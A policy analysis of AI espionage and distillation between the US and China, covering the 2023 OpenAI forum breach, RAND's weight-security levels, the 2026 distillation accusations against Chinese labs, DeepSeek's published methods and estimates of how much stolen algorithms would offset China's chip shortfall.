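In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They told employees and the board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI, because they did not consider it a threat to national security.

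This documented breach exposed information about a frontier laboratory's methods, but it has not been shown to be a theft for China. It supports two of Aschenbrenner's points: someone without a government's resources could apparently reach discussions of unpublished research, and the public did not learn of the breach for more than a year. He sent his security memo to the board after the breach.

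The most alarming claims come from two founders of Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, write that all of America's frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party). They interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including laboratory staff and former intelligence officers. In an earlier investigation that ended in early 2024, insiders told them that nation states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

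If that is true, it is far more serious than anything in the court cases. But the insiders are anonymous, and the passage about stolen weights does not name China, a laboratory or a model. One researcher described a joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory because China was "probably" spying on everything, which is only a suspicion. A former OpenAI researcher also thought China had probably penetrated the company, but said he was guessing about what its leaders believed.

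Harris and Harris cite several public cases that do not fully support their conclusion. They write that a former Google engineer passed secrets to Chinese firms, but the trial established only that he stole them, and his lawyers deny that he transferred them to anyone. They also cite a Chinese hacking group that targeted OpenAI employees in 2024, but OpenAI says its defences blocked the attempt. Their strongest example is a Chinese state-backed group that obtained a digital key from Microsoft and used it to read customers' data. This shows that Chinese hackers can breach a major American technology company's security, but not that they have taken model weights from one.

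In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, a few days after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. That leak was obvious because the files were public, but a government that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### How hard would theft be?

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, published the most widely used scale for this question in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They define five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should stop:

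| Level | Attackers it should stop | Roughly what the attackers could spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 over several days |
| 2 | Skilled individuals | $10,000 over several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million over several months |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | $10 million over a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion over several years |

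If China's leaders saw a model as decisive for national power, they could make stealing it a top-priority operation, which only level 5 security is meant to stop. The RAND researchers wrote that no laboratory could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger protection for its weights, meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically and some highly sophisticated insiders, so it did not claim that it could keep its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence agency.

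OpenAI also tightened its security in 2025. In July, the Financial Times reported that the company had limited how many employees could see its most sensitive algorithms, isolated important systems from the internet and hired more security staff. These measures are close to what Aschenbrenner had asked for, but the newspaper did not report any independent test of whether they work. Harris and Harris also found that most laboratories had improved their security somewhat since early 2024, but not enough to keep out Chinese intelligence.

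Weights and algorithmic secrets need different protection. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up a terabyte, so a laboratory can keep the files on a few closely guarded machines and limit how much data may leave them. A training method may fit on a few pages, and the researchers who use it have to know it, so limits on data transfer do little to protect it. RAND's security levels apply only to weights, so even a laboratory at level 5 could lose its methods through its staff.

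Harris and Harris attribute much of the insider risk to the many Chinese nationals at American laboratories, because the Chinese government can pressure people with relatives or money in China. They say some US citizens can be pressured in the same way. But nationality is not evidence of spying, and a laboratory that stopped hiring Chinese researchers would lose people whose work helps keep it ahead. Limiting access to each secret reduces the risk from every employee.

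One company can't keep a method secret by itself if other companies also know it. If three companies use the same unpublished method and each has an independent 20% chance of having it stolen in a given year, there is about a 49% chance that at least one will. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 safety framework that strong security at one developer is worth much less if others with similar models don't have it.

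### What a lack of public evidence can show

How much an absence of evidence counts depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. If *p* is the probability someone first gives to a theft, and *d* is the chance that the public would have heard of it by now, then after hearing nothing the probability should be:

**p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]**

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a theft has happened, but none has been reported. Their estimate should fall to about 17% if a theft would have had an 80% chance of becoming public, but only to 44% if that chance was 20%. Nobody knows the real chance, but there are good reasons to think it is low for a theft by an intelligence service.

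Ding was relatively easy to catch. He worked under his own name, pitched his company in public and returned to the United States with the files still in his account. Even so, Google missed most of the copying for 19 months. A spy who kept the job and didn't start a company might have gone unnoticed for much longer, and a hacker in China would have little reason to fear an American trial. Court records therefore contain more careless insiders than skilled foreign agents.

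Companies also have reasons to keep breaches quiet, since news of one can worry investors and customers. OpenAI kept a breach out of the news for over a year. Governments may know of other thefts and keep them secret to protect their sources.

These points make hidden theft plausible, but they don't show that it has happened. A successful theft could look the same from outside as no theft, so treating a lack of evidence as proof of China's skill would make the claim of theft impossible to disprove. The documented cases neither confirm nor rule out Aschenbrenner's prediction of a leak by mid-2026.

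Chinese models provide only indirect evidence of theft. If one used an unpublished American method, its developer might have stolen the idea, but might also have discovered it independently, hired someone who knew it, or worked out part of it through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

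## Can China get the methods without espionage?

China can largely get the methods without espionage. Chinese developers read published research, build on open models, hire people who have worked in American laboratories and invent important methods themselves. Many also use distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of other companies' models. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused several Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, against the developers' rules. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, but it doesn't reveal the unpublished methods that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect.

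### How distillation works

A weaker "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" in four steps:

1. The developer collects thousands or millions of tasks in an area where it wants the student to improve, such as coding.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally with the reasoning behind each answer.
3. The developer throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or having a model grade it.
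4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.

The training in step 4 adjusts the student's weights to make this number smaller:

**loss = −Σ log p(token the teacher wrote)**

Here p is the probability that the student gave to each token in the teacher's answer. A token that the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.1. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described distillation simply as a way to generate training data, which developers always need more of.

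DeepSeek measured the benefit using its own model R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. For a January 2025 paper, the company trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. One of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same Qwen model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. DeepSeek concluded that surpassing existing models might still take stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

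The student learns how the teacher behaves on the kinds of task in the sample. Its developer doesn't receive the teacher's weights, training code or training data, and can't see which experiments failed. Anthropic argues that the gains spread beyond the sample. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's own research found that distilled models improved in biology and hacking even when the examples contained little about either, but gives no figures. A White House memo from April concedes that distilled copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the original, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

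### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). Google reported similar attempts to copy its Gemini models the same day but named no group, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, each consisting of a prompt and the model's answer.

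In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers for some of them:

| Developer | Alleged in February | Alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
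| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
| SenseTime | not named | no total |

Alibaba's alleged total of exchanges is about 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, but not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, so part of their traffic would have served customers as well as gathered data.

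In July, a senior White House official said Moonshot had covertly distilled Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, to build its Kimi K3 (Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Anthropic's September account doesn't clearly support this. Anthropic reported that most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, a different Claude model, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it described in detail was by Zhipu, which gave up.

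On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They thought the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

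At the end of the month, OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It had recorded 16,000 attempts from more than 4,000 users during a surge on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI did not know whether all the operators were working together, and it said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

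### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is specific enough to take seriously, but Anthropic did not publish the logs that would let outsiders check it. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for export controls. The government's advisory supports the accusations, but the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them.

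Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). That leaves open whether Moonshot collected Claude's answers for other purposes. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had not replied to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported them, and none of the six companies in the September advisory answered The Next Web's questions. A Chinese embassy spokesman called that advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

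DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when the journal *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper. The company said its base model had trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such text in the last stage of that training. This explanation is plausible because such text was all over the internet by then, but it doesn't cover the later campaigns that Anthropic alleges.

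Some of the best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describes selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used OpenAI models to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These documents show that the practice is common and that people did not always hide it, but not how much it contributed to China's best models.

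A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To settle this, someone would have to train the same large model with and without American models' outputs, and no developer has published such a comparison.

### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice?

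American laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI accept that the technique has legitimate uses. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry practice. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. If the accusations are true, the Chinese companies broke those terms, but breaking a contract isn't the same as stealing. US trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, and it doesn't treat reverse engineering as improper in itself. Answers sold to customers are hardly secret, although a model's hidden reasoning comes closer to meeting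 that requirement. Copyright is also a weak basis for a claim, because in the United States it covers only works with a human author.

The case for calling it theft is stronger where fraud was involved, because opening accounts under false identities can be an offence regardless of how the customer uses the answers. Sending users' private conversations to another company without the users' knowledge may also break privacy law. No court appears to have ruled on any of the 2026 accusations.

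American developers can be accused of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on books and websites without asking the authors. Fortune (2026) made this point about Anthropic, which had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books.

In talks with the US Commerce Department in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete promises. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

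### What the United States has done about it

The April memo came from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. It told federal agencies to share intelligence with American developers and consider ways to hold foreign companies accountable, but it was a non-binding policy statement, The Next Web reported. A day earlier, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

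Critics object that the bill relies on companies' terms of service, which vary by company and can change at any time. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports proposals to limit the bill to systematic extraction combined with deliberate account fraud, and to require a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A separate bill from October would ask the US standards agency NIST to help define a distillation attack (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

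Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and the US trade blacklist were "on the table". By 15 October the government had not blacklisted any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

The companies' own defences may have had more effect. In late November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that both measures could delay Chinese models. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, was late. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation would slow updates to existing models fairly soon, because it affects post-training. Flagship models also need enormous pre-training runs, which depend on access to chips. A new US rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November and may also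 have contributed to the delays, so they don't show how much Chinese developers relied on distillation.

### What DeepSeek invented

The most important Chinese papers describe changes to how a model stores text, divides up its work and learns. Distillation can't explain these changes, because American models' answers don't contain the designs.

DeepSeek's first big advance saved memory. While a language model generates text, it keeps a record, called the key-value cache, of every earlier token so it doesn't have to process the whole text again. In the standard design, a layer with 128 attention heads (units that look for connections between tokens) stores 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses these into 576 numbers and works from the compressed version. DeepSeek published it in May 2024 with its V2 model, which used 93.3% less cache than the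 company's previous model.

DeepSeek's next model, V3, needs about 70 kilobytes of cache per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses a simpler method to shrink its cache, needs 516 kilobytes. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs about 7 gigabytes and Llama about 52. Memory is the scarcest part of a Chinese AI chip, so DeepSeek's method is especially useful to China. Outsiders can confirm the saving because DeepSeek publishes its models.

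The second advance was a better version of the mixture-of-experts model, which Google researchers had developed for language models years earlier. DeepSeek split the experts into many smaller ones and added some that every token uses. In January 2024 it reported that a model built this way performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the computation. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion (5.5%) of them for each token.

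DeepSeek reported that V2 cost 42.5% less to train than its previous model for the same amount of text. For V3, it reported 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. The September advisory criticized this figure for also leaving out the cost of distilled data. But buying a million answers to train on would cost only $50,000, at an assumed 5 cents each. If DeepSeek relied on such answers, it saved money mainly by not repeating research that the American companies had already paid for.

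DeepSeek's third advance was in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a reward for success and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. OpenAI had shown with o1 in September 2024 that this could produce much better reasoning, but kept the method secret. DeepSeek published a working recipe four months later. The model answers the same question several times, and a simple program checks each answer. Each one then gets a score relative to the others:

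**score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group**

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. A right answer then scores 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the reasoning that worked. The usual method needs a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well each answer will do. DeepSeek had already removed the second model in a February 2024 paper.

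A version called R1-Zero, given only this training and no worked examples of reasoning, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same mathematics competition. DeepSeek later said R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of the cost of V3. Whatever DeepSeek took from American models, other researchers have since used its method to get similar, if smaller, gains without learning from a stronger model.

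### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Chinese laboratories kept publishing. The gains in the table are the developers' own measurements:

| Method | How it works | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Native Sparse Attention (DeepSeek, February 2025) | The model reads summaries of earlier text and looks closely only at the most relevant passages | Writes up to 11.6 times faster with 64,000 tokens of earlier text |
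| Muon for large models (Moonshot, February 2025) | Each training step adjusts a whole grid of weights together instead of treating every weight separately | About half the training compute for the same result |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot, October 2025) | Three in four attention layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache | Up to 75% less cache and up to 6 times the output with a million tokens |
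| Engram (DeepSeek and Peking University, January 2026) | The model looks up common phrases in a table instead of computing them each time | About 3 points more on a general-knowledge test, for the same size and compute |

Most of these methods are useful on scarce or slow hardware. Engram's table can be stored in ordinary memory, which China makes in large quantities, and DeepSeek found that moving it there slowed the model by less than 3%. After DeepSeek added a later form of sparse attention to its V3.2 model in September 2025, it cut its prices by more than half, which suggests that the saving was real.

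Muon shows how freely methods cross borders. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, developed it with collaborators and published it online in late 2024. Moonshot worked out how to use it for much larger models, then trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any of the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a big run.

### Had China driven none of the key breakthroughs?

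Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that China published more AI papers than the United States but did not seem to have driven any of the key breakthroughs of recent years. He was right about the largest ideas. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind almost all language models. American and British laboratories also led in training ever larger models and teaching them to follow instructions, and OpenAI later led in training them to reason.

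Aschenbrenner's statement was a little too strong when he made it and is wrong now. DeepSeek had published its compressed cache a month before his essay came out and its simpler form of reinforcement learning four months before, though few people outside the field had noticed either. Both later became standard tools, and Moonshot built its K2 model on DeepSeek's attention design. The savings from these methods count as progress by his own measure of effective compute.

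### Papers, open models and people

Aschenbrenner was right that American laboratories had become more secretive. OpenAI left the model's size, design, training data and compute out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. American companies still publish a lot, but much less about how they train their best models.

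Open-weight models reveal part of what the papers leave out. Anyone who downloads one can see its structure and train it further, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into versions of Llama. The download doesn't usually include the training data or an explanation of how the developer chose it. Chinese companies now release many of their own strongest models this way, so American laboratories can copy Chinese methods and run them on far more chips. A method that China publishes therefore does little by itself to close the gap.

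Researchers know things that papers omit, such as which promising ideas failed. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, up from 11% in 2019. The United States employed 42%, so China can gain a lot of experience if some of its graduates return. Yonghui Wu left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance in 2025, and Shunyu Yao went from OpenAI to Tencent the same year.

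DeepSeek has relied more on researchers trained in China than on those returning from abroad. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often for just a year.

A researcher who changes jobs may use general skills but not a former employer's secrets. This rule is hard to enforce when the secret is short enough to remember.

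## How much would stolen algorithms make up for fewer chips?

If American developers have 26 times as much compute as Chinese developers and their algorithms are 10 times as efficient, their combined lead is 260-fold. Stealing every American algorithm would cut that lead to 26-fold, because China would still have fewer chips. At recent rates of progress, this would shorten China's lag from about 27 months to about 16. Stolen model weights would help sooner, because China could use the finished model without needing the chips to train it.

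### How fast do methods improve?

The faster methods improve, the more compute a lead in them is worth, and published estimates of the improvement range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next piece of text in standard collections. It fitted a formula in which the prediction error depends on the model's size, the amount of training text and the date. The compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, so methods became about 2.7 times as efficient each year, usually rounded to 3. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly gain is roughly 1.8 to 6.3 times.

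This estimate covers only pre-training, not the later training that teaches models to reason. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. A co-author has since called that assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The flaw matters here because a thief would be after the better methods that some developers have.

A later estimate uses benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, then separated the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods:

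**ability = k × log(training compute) + b**

Here k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation used the same methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, so methods became e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as efficient each year. But k is based on only 12 Llama models. Using k from the first, second or third generation alone gives 5, 4 or 20 times a year, and the full range is 1 to 50.

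The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the least compute that any model had needed to reach a given benchmark score fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score and about 60 a year in a weighted average across scores. For example, a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba used about a tenth of the training compute of a Qwen2.5 model from seven and a half months earlier and outperformed it. The method is very sensitive to unusual models, and estimates for single scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. MIRI's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

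MIRI measured catch-up, which is easier than progress at the frontier. A follower already knows that the result is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers, which is why Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate. MIRI also counted the gains from reasoning models but not the extra compute they use when they answer. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic added that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. Followers therefore get much of the 60-fold gain without stealing anything, so the figure is a poor guide to the value of American secrets.

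Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency across all training improves 10-fold a year, with a likely range of 2-fold to 50-fold. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4-fold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data. If so, a thief who takes only a short recipe misses a large part of the gain. The data take up far more storage than a recipe, and generating similar data takes compute.

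### What complete theft would leave

America's overall advantage can be estimated by multiplying its lead in compute by its lead in methods. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 26 times Huawei's, and Aschenbrenner expected the American lead in methods to be worth 10 or even 100 times more compute within a few years. Theft could close the gap in methods, but China would still have fewer chips. To make up for that through methods alone, it would need methods about 26 times as efficient as America's, which it would have to develop itself.

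The gap can be converted into time:

**months behind = 12 × log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)**

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute budgets of notable models have grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows by a factor of about 12.3 a year.

The gap in compute may be smaller than 26-fold. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if the US government allowed sales of advanced chips. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that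 gives the United States 74% of the world's existing high-end capacity and China 14%, or 5.3 times as much.

| Gap in compute | Lead in methods | Combined gap | Months behind before theft | Months behind after complete theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (Nvidia's output against Huawei's) | 10 | 260 | 27 | 16 |
| 26 | 100 | 2,600 | 38 | 16 |
| 10 (new compute, with smuggling) | 10 | 100 | 22 | 11 |
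| 5.3 (compute in place in 2025) | 10 | 53 | 19 | 8 |
| 2 (new compute, with chip sales) | 10 | 20 | 14 | 3 |

The months show what these inputs would imply by themselves, not how far behind Chinese models actually are.

On these assumptions, stealing America's algorithms would erase a tenfold lead and save China 11 months, however short of chips it is. Buying American chips freely would save it about 12 months by cutting America's compute advantage from 26-fold to twofold. Doing both would nearly close the overall gap.

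Converting the gap in compute into months depends heavily on the growth rates. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, a 26-fold gap amounts to between 10 and 11 months instead of 16. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years, which would make the gap 17 to 34 months. Anthropic, which campaigns for export controls, claims that America could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls.

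### How large can a secret lead become?

To hold a tenfold lead in algorithms, American developers must keep a lot of progress to themselves. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that lead equals 25 months of improvements that Chinese developers have neither copied nor matched. If they improve tenfold a year, it equals 12 months. A hundredfold lead takes twice as long in each case.

Secrets have often lasted for less time than that. DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models four months after OpenAI released o1. A four-month lead is equivalent to having only 1.4 times as much compute if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 2.2 times as much if they improve tenfold. Astral Codex Ten writes that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that some methods may not spread, because they depend on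 a company's private data or work well only with its own combination of models and hardware.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to measure the advantage directly by dividing differences between models into the effects of compute, methods the whole field shares, methods particular to one developer, and whatever remains. Developers have private methods that save substantial compute, and below the frontier these matter about as much as shared progress. At the frontier, compute explains much more of the difference. This suggests that stolen methods would help China most in building cheap, efficient models of moderate ability. It also makes Aschenbrenner's hundredfold lead look unlikely, though a tenfold lead remains possible if American developers have become better at keeping secrets.

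Stolen methods also lose value as American ones improve. Suppose a thief copies everything once and then loses access. If American methods improved threefold a year and Chinese developers made no improvements of their own, the tenfold American lead would return in 25 months. If Chinese methods improved twofold a year, the lead would take nearly six years to return. China's own research therefore makes the benefit of a single theft last longer. Toner warned the Senate against assuming that Chinese progress depends only on stealing.

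### From yearly output to a single training run

Yearly chip output is an imperfect stand-in for the compute in one training run. It leaves out older chips and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own, rent abroad or smuggle. It also doesn't account for differences in software or show how many chips any one developer gets.

China could also concentrate its chips on one training run. Suppose an American company gets a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and uses a fifth of that, 460,000, for its largest run. A Chinese developer that got half of Huawei's output and used it all for one run would have 440,000 H100-equivalents. But it would need most of the Huawei chips suited to training, so other Chinese developers would get very few.

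That developer would also have nothing left for research. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, because they have to test whether a method still works on a larger scale. Theft could therefore help more than the simple calculation suggests, since a thief who learns which experiments succeeded and failed doesn't have to repeat them all. If an American developer spends 20% of its compute on the final run and a Chinese one can safely spend 60%, the Chinese run is three times as large as it would otherwise be. A 26-fold gap in total compute then becomes a roughly 9-fold gap in the final run. The Chinese developer would have to keep getting new results to keep this advantage.

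### Methods that work best on large clusters

The calculation also assumes that a method saves the same share of compute however much compute a developer has, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important methods save more at larger scales. They compared small transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token after another. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold gain.

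The other large gain came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Together these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other improvements they tested each cut compute by less than half, and by about the same share at any scale.

If an American secret resembles the transformer, it is worth less to a developer with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates from the same experiments that the transformer's gain was 6.3-fold at one scale and 26-fold with 30 times as much compute. Suppose a secret method follows that pattern and gives an American developer a tenfold gain. A Chinese developer with 1/26 as much compute would gain only about 2.6-fold. Stealing the method would then reduce the American lead from 260-fold (26 times the compute multiplied by the tenfold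 gain) to about 100-fold, measured in the compute that the old method would need.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once they outgrow the developer's compute:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. When T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing.

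No one knows how many of today's secrets follow this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million weights, and they extrapolated from their experiments to recent training runs, which use about 100,000 times as much compute. They didn't test reasoning training or other advances since 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods that help most at large scale because they were all scaling up. Chinese developers have good reason to look for methods that help at smaller scale, and several of DeepSeek's inventions save memory or compute on modest hardware. Astral Codex Ten doubts that this has made Chinese models more compute-efficient than American ones overall.

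### Experience and different chips

A stolen document may not be enough to reproduce a method without practical knowledge of training. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) lists this knowledge separately from algorithms and weights among the things China might want to steal. Aschenbrenner thought Chinese laboratories already had it, and their large training runs on Nvidia chips largely support his view. The laboratories have much less experience with such runs on Huawei's chips.

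Small differences in settings can decide whether a method works. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with one older training technique once each step used more than 128 examples. Other researchers had found settings that made the same technique work almost as well as its modern replacement. American developers choose settings to suit the memory, number formats and networks of Nvidia's or Google's chips. A developer using an Ascend cluster may have to find new settings, rewrite parts of the software and check that the method still helps.

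The compute needed to adapt a stolen method depends on the method. A simple change to the training data might need almost no adaptation, while a method for dividing a model among thousands of chips might need a complete redesign. Suppose a developer tests 50 versions of a stolen method, each with 1% of the compute it plans to use for the final training run. Together, the tests use half as much compute as the final run. That is far less compute than discovering the method would take, but the developer already has too few chips.

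### What stolen weights would give China

Stolen weights differ from stolen algorithms because an American company has already done the training. A thief who gets them can run the model without closing the 26-fold gap in chips or learning how the developer trained it. Lohn argues that the motive for stealing weights is growing as leading models become useful for hacking. In April 2026 he gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos. Outsiders couldn't freely test it, so he said China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. He added that companies like Anthropic are even more attractive targets because they also hold information about thousands of newly discovered software flaws.

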